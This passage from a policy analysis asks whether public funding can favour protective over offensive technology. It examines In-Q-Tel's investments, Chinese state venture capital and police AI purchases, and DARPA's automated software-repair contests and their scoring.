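The Air Force results measure the amount of innovation by counting contracts, investments and patents, regardless of their purpose. One of the study's examples is Anduril, a start-up whose first US government contract was an Open award in 2019. By the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in military contracts, and in 2024 the Air Force chose it as one of two companies to go forward with a new drone combat aircraft. This is a success for military procurement, but not obviously for protection. Anduril also already had venture capital, so it might have grown just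 as fast without the $50,000 award.

### Whether public money displaces private money

A subsidy achieves little if companies respond by cutting their own spending, which economists call crowding out. The opposite, crowding in, occurs when public money leads private investors to spend more.

Public funding for military research seems to increase private research spending. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) studied industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and individual companies in France. Governments may give research money to industries that are already growing, which would make the money look more effective than it is. The researchers therefore used predicted changes in military research spending, because military budgets often change for reasons unrelated to an industry's commercial prospects. According to the 2019 working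 paper by Moretti and colleagues, a 10% increase in government-funded research led to a 5–6% increase in privately funded research in the same industry or company. In an industry where the government spends $100 million and companies spend $400 million, an extra $10 million of public money would lead companies to spend another $20–24 million.

They also found that productivity rose and that companies in the same industry abroad increased their research. The extra research abroad is a bonus if it is on vaccines, but if it is on finding software flaws, some of it may take place in rival states. The finding concerns only the amount of research. Military research includes radar, missiles and trauma medicine, so an average across all of it cannot show whether protection improved relative to attack.

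The evidence on public venture capital is more mixed. Josh Lerner, an economist at Harvard Business School and probably its best-known critic, argued in *Boulevard of Broken Dreams* (2009) that public efforts to promote start-ups have failed far more often than they have succeeded. He gave two main reasons. The first is that officials often design the programs badly. They make funds too small to matter or so large that they push out private investors, expect results too soon, or insist on spending in regions and industries where start-ups have little chance. The second is that interest groups capture the money, so it goes to well-connected companies or investors instead of the best ones.

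Some evidence from outside Lerner's work fits this account. *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital* (Brander, Egan and Hellmann, 2008) found signs that government-backed funds in Canada crowded out private ones and gave companies less useful help. Some companies' repeated wins of Conventional awards from the Air Force look like a mild form of capture. In China, according to *Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, local leaders' career incentives and private capitalists' interests complicate the central government's plans for its investment funds, and the technical nature of the investments makes the funds hard to supervise.

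Lerner recommends that governments offering venture capital require private investors to put in money alongside them, because investors who risk their own money are less likely to back hopeless companies. Defenders of public venture capital can cite Brander, Du and Hellmann (2015), *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital*, which compared companies across countries. Those with both public and private investors raised more money than those with private investors alone, and much more than those with public investors alone. Markets with more public venture capital also had more venture-funded companies and more money per company, which suggests that public funds did not simply replace private ones.

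The effect may depend on how much of a company's venture capital is public, though. In a 2010 draft of the study, Brander and colleagues reported that companies were more likely to go public or find a buyer if a moderate share of their venture capital came from government-sponsored funds, and less likely if a large share did. The increase appeared only with funds that governments supported but did not own outright, and the decrease came mostly from investments made when private venture capital was plentiful. These results are encouraging for a government-backed firm like In-Q-Tel, which takes small stakes alongside private investors, but discouraging for a government that plans to invest in AI companies during a boom.

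If private investors undervalue protection, however, the private co-investment that Lerner recommends as a safeguard may screen out the companies for which public money would make the most difference.

### China's public investors in AI

China has tried public venture capital on a much larger scale. In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) traced the investments of 1,863 Chinese government funds with total capital of $912 billion. They followed the money through up to four layers of ownership, because most of it reached companies by way of other funds. Between 2000 and 2023 the funds put $184 billion into 9,623 AI firms.

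Their results partly answer Lerner. The AI firms that public funds backed increased their software output by around 500% after the investment, faster than privately backed firms did. One would expect them to do badly if the funds had merely rewarded friends or failing companies. Public funds were also more common than private ones in poorer provinces, where private investors might have missed good companies. Of the firms that received both kinds of money, about 71% received public money first. Private investors were more likely to follow when a public fund had chosen the company directly instead of investing through another fund.

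But this evidence is observational. The public funds chose firms that had produced much less software at the time of investment, and a small company can grow quickly in percentage terms while adding little. A firm that goes from 1 product to 6 grows by 500%, while one that goes from 3 to 12 grows by only 300% but adds almost twice as many products. Beraja and colleagues say more evidence is needed on whether the returns justify the cost, and they warn about corruption. Private investors may follow public ones because the state has found good companies, or because official backing makes a company safer in China whatever its quality.

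Cheng and colleagues come closer to isolating an effect. A 2014 change to China's budget law made it harder for local governments to pay subsidies, and many turned to venture capital instead. Cities that had relied more on subsidies then expanded their public venture capital more. In those cities, fewer new firms appeared, but patents and private venture investment increased. This suggests that venture capital did better than the subsidies it replaced, though the benefit of starting the funds is hard to separate from the benefit of ending bad subsidies. Cheng and colleagues also cite a field experiment in which Chinese firms often resisted investors with state links because they expected them to interfere in management.

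Despite its size, the Chinese program seems to have invested in much the same industries as private investors. AI received 23% of the money invested by government funds and 21% of that invested by private funds, and four of the top five sectors were the same for both. The public funds may have followed the market, or private investors may have followed the government, in which case the similarity would itself be a result of steering. The figures are consistent with either explanation.

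### A state that did steer AI

The clearest evidence that a state can change the direction of AI comes from the Chinese police, who buy from AI companies rather than invest in them. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines records of local unrest, police purchases of facial recognition and new software from the companies that make it. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation (a measure of how much unrest typically varies) led purchases to rise by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Because places with more unrest might differ in other ways, the paper repeats the analysis using only the part of unrest predicted by local weather and by unrest elsewhere in China that day. The effect was somewhat larger, at 0.35 to 0.38.

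The purchases changed what companies made. Within two years of a first police contract that followed local unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6%. The increase included both surveillance software for the government and software for businesses. The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting, although exports were rare, with 176 deals among 7,837 firms. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that other AI firms lost out.

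Part of the effect came from data. Companies need huge numbers of images to train facial recognition, and police cameras supply them. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) measured how companies' output changed after their first police contract, and compared contracts from places with many cameras per person with contracts from places with few. Over three years, a contract from a place with many cameras led to about 1.9 more commercial products (20.2%) and 2.9 more government products (51.9%) than one from a place with few. In a 2020 draft, Beraja and colleagues argued that the state may shape the direction of innovation because it collects so much of the data companies need.

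A government that wanted defensive tools could use the same methods. It could promise to buy tools that repair flaws in hospital software, and give developers controlled access to records of past attacks that no private company holds. Nobody has shown that these methods would work as well as they did for surveillance, where the police wanted a product that companies already knew how to make.

The Chinese case is also a warning about premise 3. The purchases succeeded by the police's own standard, since bad weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology. The police might well call that protection, but it made the state harder for protesters to challenge. A government that wants to control its citizens can steer AI equally well, and most of the causal evidence that steering works comes from such a government.

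### From more innovation to more protection

The evidence for premise 2 is fairly strong that public money can increase innovation and that the design of the program matters a great deal. It is much weaker that public money can make protection advance faster than attack. The police studies do examine the direction of innovation, but toward surveillance. The studies of military research, Air Force awards and venture capital mostly examine the amount of innovation, and none of them measures whether anyone became harder to attack.

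More innovation does not automatically help defenders. Suppose a program increases all research on software flaws by 20% without changing the split between attack and defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model implies that this could leave defenders better or worse off, depending on how thoroughly they already search for flaws. A study that found the 20% increase would convincingly demonstrate additionality, but it would not show whether attackers or defenders gained.

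The usual measures also miss much of what makes protection valuable. A patent on a better tool for finding software flaws counts the same whether its owner sells to hospitals or to a spy agency. An acquired start-up counts as a success for its investors even if the buyer shuts down the product. Free security software that thousands of organizations use may produce no patent, no venture investment and no sale, so these studies would miss it.

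The studies also do not measure time in the way a funder would need. Howell and colleagues followed companies for at least 37 months after the last award. If a losing company received its first patent in the fourth year, the award may have sped up the invention by a year or two instead of making it possible. For differential technology development, a year or two could be well worth paying for, but the studies do not report how many months the awards saved or whether attackers gained as much time.

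A better test is possible in computer security. An agency that already scores applications for security awards could follow the companies just above and just below the cutoff. It could record when hospitals or water plants first used their products and how many break-ins those customers suffered afterwards. The agency would need many customers to study, because serious break-ins are uncommon, and a way to find out about break-ins that victims don't disclose. This test would not work for pandemics, because there are too few of them to compare outcomes. A funder would have to rely on indirect measures, such as how many days it takes to design a vaccine and produce the first million doses.

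## What government investment arms choose to fund

Premise 3 is that public funders choose the defensive options. The best evidence of whether an investment arm does this is the list of companies it invests in. In-Q-Tel, which the CIA founded, has published much of its list.

### How In-Q-Tel invests

Government agencies begin by describing what they need. The U.S. Army's *Armaments Center partners with IQT to boost national security innovation* describes a partnership in which the Army gives In-Q-Tel a set of technical problems and In-Q-Tel searches its network for companies that could solve them. In-Q-Tel's other listed partners include the CIA, the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security, U.S. Cyber Command, and the British and Australian intelligence communities.

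In-Q-Tel looks into about 1,000 companies a year, according to the journalist Erik German's *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* (2025). Junior staff search newsletters and blogs for promising start-ups and call them, so that the fund also sees companies that have not applied. Its own specialists then examine the technology. One chief executive recalled "a bunch of PhDs" who spent two or three months asking questions that no commercial customer had asked.

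If a company passes, In-Q-Tel buys a small stake and often pays for a work program to adapt the product to an agency's needs. Altaeros, for example, made an uncrewed blimp that carries a communications antenna. It tore apart during a demonstration for a government agency. The agency suggested buying stronger fabric from a military supplier, and that solved the problem.

Private investors provide most of the money. In-Q-Tel has said they usually invest around $40 for every dollar of its own, which would make its share about 2%. Agencies then test the product and decide whether to keep using it. In-Q-Tel calls these outcomes "pilots and adoptions" and values them more than profit.

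Agencies benefit partly by learning about new technologies early. A senior CIA official told In-Q-Tel that part of its value was "no surprises", because it had usually briefed him on a new technology months before he heard of it elsewhere. An investment that mainly provides this early knowledge may not speed up the technology's development at all.

State venture capital can fund protective products that private investors overlook. Bounce Imaging makes a camera-covered ball that police officers or soldiers throw into a room before entering. The market is too small to interest most large venture funds, but In-Q-Tel invested in 2018, and Bounce's chief executive says the company has since tripled its staff. In-Q-Tel's chief of staff, Yan Zheng, told German that the fund will accept a company that won't even double its investors' money if the government gets a useful product. In-Q-Tel still wants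 companies to have some commercial market, which would rule out a vaccine against a virus that nobody has built.

Siviq's *In Q Tel Inc*, a copy of the fund's tax filing for the year to March 2025, shows $114 million in government money and $134 million in expenses. The fund had $981 million in assets, including $506 million in mission-related investments and $362 million in publicly traded securities. ProPublica's *In Q Tel Inc* shows annual contributions of between $93 million and $128 million over the previous eight years.

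In-Q-Tel closed its 800th investment in early 2025, compared with a total of 325 eight years earlier, according to The Washington Times (2025). In-Q-Tel does not disclose how much it has invested overall. German estimates the total at $1.8 billion or more based on its tax filings, or a little over $2 million per investment.

### What In-Q-Tel has bought

Six issues of In-Q-Tel's *IQT Quarterly Recap*, from winter 2024 to spring 2026, list 56 companies that joined its portfolio. The table sorts them by In-Q-Tel's description of their main product. A product is protective if it mainly prevents or detects attacks, intrusions or leaks, and offensive if it mainly helps someone carry out attacks. Military drones and uncrewed boats count as offensive, although armies also use them to scout. Everything else, including software for military logistics, is general-purpose.

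| Category | Companies | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective | 6 | 11% | Armadin, Cylake, EchoMark, Edera, Insane Cyber, SkySafe |
| Offensive | 4 | 7% | Dreadnode, Firestorm, HavocAI, Neros |
| General-purpose | 46 | 82% | Makers of chips, batteries, quantum computers and data centers |

Most of the protective companies work on computer security. For instance, Insane Cyber monitors industrial systems, and Cylake sells a security platform to organizations that do not want to depend on a public cloud. EchoMark puts a different invisible watermark in each copy of a document, which can help the owner trace a leak. SkySafe detects and tracks unauthorized drones.

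Two of the classifications are debatable. Armadin's software agents attack a customer's own systems to find weaknesses, according to In-Q-Tel's *Quarterly Recap Blog*. Dreadnode works on what In-Q-Tel calls "offensive security", a term that often means the same kind of authorized testing. Counting both companies as protective gives seven protective and three offensive, while counting both as offensive gives five of each. Either way, more than four-fifths of the companies make products that could help both attackers and defenders.

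None of the 56 companies focuses mainly on biosecurity. The closest may be Elegen, which makes long strands of DNA quickly. Its product could speed up vaccine research, but also many other kinds of biology. In-Q-Tel has worked on biosecurity in other ways. Its tax filing for the year to March 2021 lists a director of B.Next, a unit that studied how technology could help contain epidemics.

The main holding in media forensics is GetReal Security, which detects deepfakes and impersonation. In-Q-Tel joined its $17.5 million funding round in March 2025, alongside investors including Cisco and Capital One, according to SecurityWeek's *GetReal Security Raises $17.5 Million to Tackle Gen-AI Threats*. GetReal is missing from the six recaps, so even the published list of new investments is incomplete. In-Q-Tel's research lab has also entered a deepfake-detection contest.

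In-Q-Tel's two best-known investments, Palantir and Anduril, are older. Palantir sells software that analyzes large amounts of data for armies and intelligence agencies, so it counts as general-purpose under the same rule. Anduril counts as offensive because it makes autonomous weapons, though it also sells equipment that stops hostile drones.

The table gives a $250,000 stake the same weight as a $3 million one. That may matter more in future, because In-Q-Tel plans to make fewer, larger investments. Its chief executive, Steve Bowsher, named autonomy, contested logistics (supplying troops under attack) and critical infrastructure as priorities, according to Axios' *In-Q-Tel pivots strategy for "forward-deployed" warfare and espionage* (2026). Investments in critical infrastructure could include many that protect it. In-Q-Tel wrote in its summer 2025 recap that it was "doubling down" on cyber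 investments that strengthen American infrastructure.

### Twenty

The recaps also omit Twenty, which builds AI systems for offensive cyber operations. Former military hackers and security professionals founded it in 2024, expecting the Pentagon to do more of its own hacking. Several of the founders, including the chief executive, Joseph Lin, had worked at the security company Palo Alto Networks.

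In 2025 In-Q-Tel joined a $38 million funding round for the cyber warfare startup Twenty. That summer Twenty signed contracts worth up to $12.6 million, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Hackers Go on Offense With Help From Cyber Startup* (2025). In June 2026 it raised another $100 million at a $1 billion valuation. "We were founded to industrialize cyber warfare," Lin told Axios (*Cyber warfare startup Twenty is now worth $1 billion*). Lin confirmed that Twenty had contracts with the military and the intelligence community but declined to give details.

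It is unclear how much difference In-Q-Tel made to Twenty. *CIA-backed investor helped top German drones firm break into US*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, puts In-Q-Tel's typical investment at less than $3 million, which would have been under 8% of Twenty's $38 million round. General Catalyst, a venture firm that also backed Twenty early, manages $32 billion and could easily have replaced that money.

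In-Q-Tel's contacts may have been more valuable than its money. In the same Reuters story, Sven Kruck, co-chief executive of the drone maker Quantum Systems, credited American investors including In-Q-Tel with helping the company gain access in Washington and win work with the CIA and the FBI. Twenty may have needed such help less, since its team already included veterans of Cyber Command and the National Security Agency. Twenty's case is therefore better evidence of what In-Q-Tel is willing to fund than of how its funding affects a company.

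In-Q-Tel's funding choices matter because private money in cybersecurity already leans toward protection. The industry overwhelmingly sells defense, according to The Next Web's *A startup that builds offensive cyber weapons just became a $1bn unicorn*. Banks and hospitals buy protection, while the lawful customers for tools that break into other people's systems are mostly governments. A government that invests in such tools and then buys them could therefore shift the field toward attack, even if most of its security investments are protective.

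The Next Web also raises the risk of escalation and the question of who decides when to use a capability that a private company has built. Twenty designs its tools to require human judgment, according to Washington Technology's *Twenty closes $100M Series B round for offensive cyber tech development*. This keeps a person involved in operations but leaves open which ones the government should carry out and who should review them.

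### The October 2026 agreement

In October 2026 the Pentagon announced an agreement with the CIA and In-Q-Tel to get commercial technology to the military faster. In-Q-Tel will look for companies and vet their technology, while the Pentagon finds military sponsors and ways to bring the products into use. Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters* (2026) gives the six areas in which In-Q-Tel will search:

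- AI for practical military use
- manufacturing with living cells (biomanufacturing)
- ways to keep forces supplied under attack
- quantum technology and an information advantage on the battlefield
- directed energy, in large quantities
- hypersonics, also in large quantities

None of the six is mainly protective under the rule in the table. Directed energy comes closest, because lasers and microwaves can shoot down drones and missiles, but they can also be used to attack. Hypersonics largely means missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The other four are general-purpose. Biomanufacturing could produce vaccines, and work on battlefield information could include secure communications, but neither category has to include protective work.

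The agreement also sets a measure of success. Michael Dodd, the Pentagon official in charge of critical technologies, wants working prototypes in field tests with military commands within 12 months. A new missile or a tool that repairs flaws in military networks would meet that standard. A flaw-repair tool for small hospitals would meet it only if the military also tested the tool, no matter how much harm it prevented.

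### The NATO and British funds

In-Q-Tel's growing investment in Europe has caused some unease there. Marie-Agnes Strack-Zimmermann, who chairs the European Parliament's security and defense committee, told Reuters that In-Q-Tel is not a purely financial investor, because its mandate is to secure the best technologies for American intelligence. European governments have their own investment arms, but they did not set them up mainly to fund protective technology either.

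The NATO Innovation Fund has about €1 billion from 24 members of the alliance, not including the United States. The fund invests in fields such as AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and space to strengthen the allies' defense, security and resilience. Its first four direct investments, in 2024, went to makers of military ground robots, AI chips, lightweight composite materials and materials manufactured in orbit. None of these companies mainly sells protective technology, though the fund's resilience goal could justify investing in a great deal of it.

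Britain's National Security Strategic Investment Fund most closely resembles In-Q-Tel. The government started it in 2018 with up to £85 million and runs it with the state-owned British Business Bank. It invests alongside private funds in dual-use technology that the country's security agencies might want.

The Sovereign AI Unit, another British body, can spend up to £500 million, nearly six times the security fund's starting budget. It aims to build up AI companies and capabilities in Britain so that the country relies less on foreign ones. A British company that secures AI systems could fit this mandate, but so could one that trains a more capable model. The unit could therefore fulfil its mandate without improving anyone's security.

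### Whether offense can protect

Defenders of these funds can reply that the funds' job is national security, and that protection is only one way to provide it. In-Q-Tel has never claimed to practice differential technology development. In its tax filing, it gives its aim as sustaining "military and intelligence overmatch", or clear superiority over adversaries. *How The CIA Began Investing In Silicon Valley*, a Stanford interview with Gilman Louie, In-Q-Tel's first chief executive, describes the fund's purpose as getting technology into use for intelligence and defense. By that standard, an investment in Twenty could be a success.

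Its defenders also argue that offense prevents attacks. Lin says that deterrence in cyberspace works only if adversaries face "credible consequences", and points to Chinese hackers who are already inside American infrastructure. FedScoop reports that John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, has spoken of using both a sword and a shield to deter and disrupt such attacks. In-Q-Tel makes a related case for large numbers of cheap military systems, which it calls "asymmetric deterrence". Its spring 2025 recap describes this as a strategy of quantity, innovation and resilience instead of traditional firepower.

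A simple model shows when this argument works. Suppose an attacker gains *G* from a successful break-in and succeeds with probability *s*. The victim's government retaliates with probability *r*, at a cost to the attacker of *L*. The attacker then goes ahead if

*s* × *G* > *r* × *L*

Protection lowers an attack's chance of success, *s*, while better offensive tools raise the attacker's loss from retaliation, *L*. As an invented example, suppose a successful attack gains the attacker 100 (*G*), *s* is 50%, the chance of retaliation (*r*) is 10%, and *L* is 200. The attacker expects to gain 50 and lose 20, so it attacks. The government could prevent this by cutting *s* below 20% or raising *L* above 500.

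Now suppose the attacker is a criminal gang that hides behind other people's computers, so the chance of retaliation is only 1%. Retaliation would have to cost the gang more than 5,000 to deter it, but cutting its chance of success below 2% would still make the attack unattractive. The required *s* is lower because the expected cost of retaliation has fallen to 2.

Protection that is too weak to deter the gang still helps. If it reduces the gang's chance of success from 50% to 10%, it prevents four-fifths of the successful break-ins even though the gang keeps trying. A threat of retaliation that is too weak to deter the gang may prevent no break-ins.

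So offense can deter a rival state that expects to be caught, and a government may reasonably want some of it. But it is not differential technology development, because retaliation leaves hospitals and water plants as easy to break into as before and gives rival states a reason to build similar tools. A government that wants to exploit an unknown software flaw also has a reason to keep it secret, which leaves its own country's systems exposed to the same flaw. Technology that identifies attackers more reliably has a better claim to be protective, because it raises *r* without giving anyone a new way to break in.

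Premise 3 therefore does not hold for In-Q-Tel under its present mandate. It buys protective technology when its partners want some, along with a lot of general-purpose technology and some weapons. A government that wanted its investment arm to favor protection would have to write that into the mandate, for example by reserving part of the budget for protective products. It would also have to change who can request technology. In-Q-Tel's partners are mostly intelligence, military and law enforcement agencies, so a small hospital has no direct way to ask for what it needs.

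### What outsiders cannot check

Any count of In-Q-Tel's holdings is uncertain because part of the portfolio is secret. In-Q-Tel says it announces most of its investments, and The Washington Times reports that hundreds remain undisclosed. Suppose that 200 of the first 800 investments are secret and that 11% of the other 600, or 66, are protective, the same share as in the recent sample. Protective investments would then be about 8% of the 800 if none of the secret ones is protective, and about 33% if all of them are. They would be a minority in either case, but the range is too wide to show whether their share has risen or fallen over time.

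Results are even harder to check. Integrated Tactical Technologies makes a microphone that fits over a back tooth. Its chief executive told German that the device would not exist without In-Q-Tel, but could not say who buys it. The head of Bounce Imaging says that some military units stopped taking one type of casualty after they began using its camera. The company cannot name the units, so outsiders cannot compare their casualties with those of similar units that lacked the camera.

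Secrecy also makes conflicts of interest harder to judge. In-Q-Tel's board includes investors and company executives, and some trustees have had ties to companies the fund backed. TechCrunch's *Has GetReal cracked the code on AI deepfakes?* (2025) names a GetReal co-founder who also sits on In-Q-Tel's board. Such overlaps can be innocent, since people who understand a new security field well enough to oversee investments in it often work in it. In-Q-Tel requires trustees with a conflict to disclose it and stay out of the decision, unless a majority of the board members without a conflict grants a waiver.

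The overlap is not evidence that anyone broke these rules, but outsiders have little way to check. According to the tax filing, In-Q-Tel does not make its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy or financial statements public. The filing does summarize the conflict rules, and it reports one $593,748 transaction with a trustee. The published data do not state the transaction's purpose or connect it to GetReal.

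Some of this secrecy is hard to avoid, because a published list of what intelligence agencies buy would help their targets. But an auditor with a security clearance could sort the whole portfolio into categories by a stated rule, then publish the totals and the number of products in each category that agencies later adopted, without naming any companies.

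## Prizes for finding and fixing software flaws

Most of what In-Q-Tel's companies have achieved is secret. DARPA's two contests for automatic software repair are much easier to judge, because DARPA published the scores and the competitors released code. The contests are a good test of premise 4, that people use publicly funded protective technology and that it narrows offensive technology's lead. In both contests, teams built cyber reasoning systems, which find, confirm and repair flaws in other software without human help.

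### The 2016 contest and its winner

Finding and repairing flaws used to be slow manual work. The Heartbleed flaw left about half a million secure web servers open to theft and went undiscovered for nearly two and a half years, according to DARPA (2016). DARPA hoped that machines could do the work in seconds. More than 100 teams entered its Cyber Grand Challenge, and in August 2016 seven machines played the final in Las Vegas for prizes of $2 million, $1 million and $750,000. Each machine had to protect programs that nobody had analyzed before and keep them working, while looking for weaknesses in its opponents' copies, according to DARPA's *CGC*.

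The rules rewarded attack as well as defense. In each round, a machine's score for each program was

score = 100 × *A* × *S* × *E*

where *A* (availability) ran from 0 to 1 and fell if the program slowed down or lost features, *S* (security) ran from 1 to 2 and fell if opponents broke in, and *E* (evaluation) ran from 1 to 2 and rose if the machine broke into opponents' copies. A machine that did everything right scored 400. A machine that did nothing at all scored 200 if no opponent had a working attack on that program and 100 if one did.

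The pseudonymous blogger fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, calculated from DARPA's data that a machine that did nothing would have scored 258,500 points, enough for third place and $750,000. The winner, Mayhem, scored 270,042, even though it stopped working for roughly the last 30 of the 96 rounds. The calculation may overstate the idle machine's score, because some attacks that failed against repaired programs might have succeeded against unrepaired ones. But the active machines often lost points when their programs slowed down or stopped working properly. A hospital faces a similar choice when a security update might disrupt its equipment.

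Mayhem then played against 14 human teams at DEF CON, a hacking conference, and came last with 72,047 points. The best human team scored 113,555. The organizers, LegitBS (2016), noted that Mayhem had pulled ahead of some human teams several times during the game.

The contest led to a product. A little over a year later, the Pentagon gave Mayhem's maker, ForAllSecure, a two-year contract worth at least $1 million to look for flaws in military systems, including Navy ships and aircraft. The contract listed only defensive uses, though Mayhem could also be used for attacks, according to CyberScoop's *The tech behind the DARPA Grand Challenge winner will now be used*. The company's chief executive, David Brumley, had set Mayhem's offensive abilities aside because he thought defense mattered more. He also turned down foreign customers, including the governments of China and Israel, according to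 Packet Storm's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs For The Pentagon*. In 2020 the Pentagon awarded the company another $45 million over five years to test the software in weapon systems, according to C4ISRNET's *DIU awards 45M contract for weapon systems cybersecurity* (2020).

ForAllSecure, which later renamed itself Mayhem Security, had raised at least $36 million from investors by the time Bugcrowd, a larger security company, bought it and took on all 11 of its employees. By then Mayhem was also selling training environments to developers of large language models, according to CyberScoop's *Bugcrowd acquires Mayhem Security to advance AI-powered security testing*. The prize produced a tool that people used for years, but its best-documented user was the military. A company of 11 people could not protect everything from household appliances to military platforms, as DARPA had hoped to do.

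### What the AI Cyber Challenge rewarded

DARPA tried again in 2023 with the AI Cyber Challenge. Its partner ARPA-H, the US government's agency for ambitious health research, contributed $20 million, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. Instead of attacking one another as before, teams worked on open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, because hospitals, banks and utilities depend on it. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. The prizes came to $29.5 million, according to DARPA (2024), including $2 million for each finalist. The top three in the final received another $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

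The organizers planted flaws in copies of real programs. One was curl, which transfers data over the internet and whose maintainer examined the planted flaws in daniel.haxx.se's *AIxCC curl details* (2025). The points for each kind of submission appear in Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a study of the contest presented at the USENIX Security conference:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
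| Proof of a flaw (an input that makes the program crash or misbehave) | 1 to 2 |
| Fix | 3 to 6 |
| Judgment on whether someone else's bug report is valid | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle linking the proof, the fix and any bug report for one flaw | −7 to 7 |

The first three lost value with time. A submission earned its full points multiplied by

0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time)

so a fix that arrived 3 hours into a 12-hour task earned 6 × 0.875 = 5.25 points, and one that arrived at the deadline earned 3.

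A system that immediately proved a flaw but didn't fix it earned 2 points. If it also fixed the flaw and linked the two submissions, it earned 6 more for the fix and 4 for the link, for a total of 12. Teams therefore had a strong reason to work on repair, even though the first half of the job, finding the flaw, is the same for an attacker. They earned no points for turning a crash into a working break-in, whereas in 2016 a successful attack could double a machine's score for a program.

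Teams also lost points for wrong submissions, but not many. The organizers multiplied a team's score on each task by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, and one that was right half the time lost about 6%. The penalties still decided second place. Theori, a company with staff in the United States and South Korea, would have beaten the New York firm Trail of Bits by 227.0 points to 220.0 if neither had lost points for errors. Theori lost 16.3 points and came third, which cost it $1.5 million. Trail of Bits (2025) credited its result largely to accurate fixes and bundles.

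A 6% penalty understates the burden that a tool that is wrong half the time puts on the volunteers who maintain most open-source software, because someone has to read every report. The curl project has since stopped paying for bug reports because it received so many worthless ones written with AI, according to AISLE's *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*. A funder who wanted tools that maintainers would welcome could have set a much harsher penalty.

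The rules also gave teams little reason to keep their systems cheap. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language-model use in the final, but a small software project may need a system that runs on one machine. Zhang and colleagues suggest a separate track with tight limits on resources.

DARPA also steered the technology by requiring teams to agree to publish their systems under an open-source license before they could collect their prizes and compete in the final. A hospital supplier can therefore use the winning system for free, but so can a criminal. This requirement would be hard to justify if the systems only found flaws. It is easier to justify because they also write and test repairs, which help defenders much more than attackers.

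### What the seven systems found and fixed

The AI Cyber Challenge final lasted about 143 hours, with no human intervention allowed. The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and fixed 43, taking an average of 45 minutes to submit a fix, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, a larger group of systems found 22 of 59 and fixed 15. These totals count a flaw as fixed if any team fixed it, so no single system did this well.

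Some sources give lower percentages for the same result. In August 2025, DARPA's program manager, Andrew Carney, announced on stage that the systems had found 77% of the planted flaws and fixed 61%. Those figures, which appear in his slides in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, were based on 70 planted flaws. The contest's administrator later determined that there had been only 63, which raises the percentages to 86% and 68%. DARPA's corrected announcement describes the 68% in one place as a share of the flaws that teams identified, but it is a share of all 63. The teams fixed 80% of the 54 flaws they found.

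Even at 68% coverage, an attacker who held ten flaws would have about a 98% chance that at least one worked.

DARPA's figure of about $152 is per completed task, which Carney's slides define as a single proof, fix, judgment or bundle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* instead reports it as the average cost of finding and fixing a flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models. At $152 each, that would buy about 2,360 completed tasks, or 37 for every planted flaw. Dividing the spending by the 43 flaws fixed gives about $8,300 per flaw. One team working alone might pay less, since rivals often repaired the same flaw. Companies pay outside researchers from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a flaw, so whether $8,300 is a good price depends on how serious the flaw is.

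The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. Sources disagree about how many because they counted at different stages:

- DARPA announced 18 at the end of the final, while reports to the software's maintainers were still under way.
- Zhang and colleagues list 25 distinct flaws in 10 projects, using the organizers' database. Teams fixed 12 of them.
- Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, counts 27 possible flaws that security engineers managed to reproduce afterwards.

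Some of the 27 did not matter for security. The maintainers of Apache POI, which reads office documents, warn users to expect errors of any kind when it processes a file, so they do not treat an error as a security flaw. Other projects had already changed the code, and an existing tool had found one of the flaws first. Many of the 25 on the other list only make a program crash or run out of memory. An attacker could use such a flaw to interrupt a service, but not necessarily to steal anything.

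### Reliability, simple methods and wrong fixes

Zhang and colleagues also tested how hard the tasks were by running fuzzing, a standard technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it fail. Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in programs written in C, but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, which often reject an input unless it follows a complicated format.

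The researchers tested the fuzzer under laboratory conditions, running it only on the parts of each program that contained flaws and allowing it up to three attempts of six hours each. The finalists' systems had to search entire programs, divide their computing power among many tasks and recover from their own errors.

Recovering from errors mattered most for the ranking. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 392.8 points, against 219.4 for Trail of Bits, and earned most of its lead after its closest rivals' systems had stopped. In the seven-phase final, Trail of Bits' system showed no activity after the third phase, and Theori's showed none after the fourth. 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for proofs, but a bug in its software for submitting fixes left it with only 14.2 points for fixes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished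 in the top three. In 2016, a machine that did nothing could also have finished in the top three.

Team Atlanta likewise described the contest as a test of "extreme engineering reliability" as well as new ideas. The ranking is therefore poor evidence about which technique finds the most flaws, because a system that crashes scores nothing however good its technique. Reliability is still worth testing, because a hospital supplier needs software that keeps running and academic research seldom rewards the work this takes.

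The quality of the fixes is more worrying. Zhang and colleagues gave two baseline AI agents the proof of each planted flaw and asked them to repair the flaw. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose programming tool, and the other was a simple agent built for security repairs. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Automatic checks confirmed that the program still compiled, the proof no longer worked and the usual tests passed. Two reviewers then read the fixes.

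| Agent | Flaws with a fix that passed the automatic checks | Of these, flaws with no correct fix | Share wrong |
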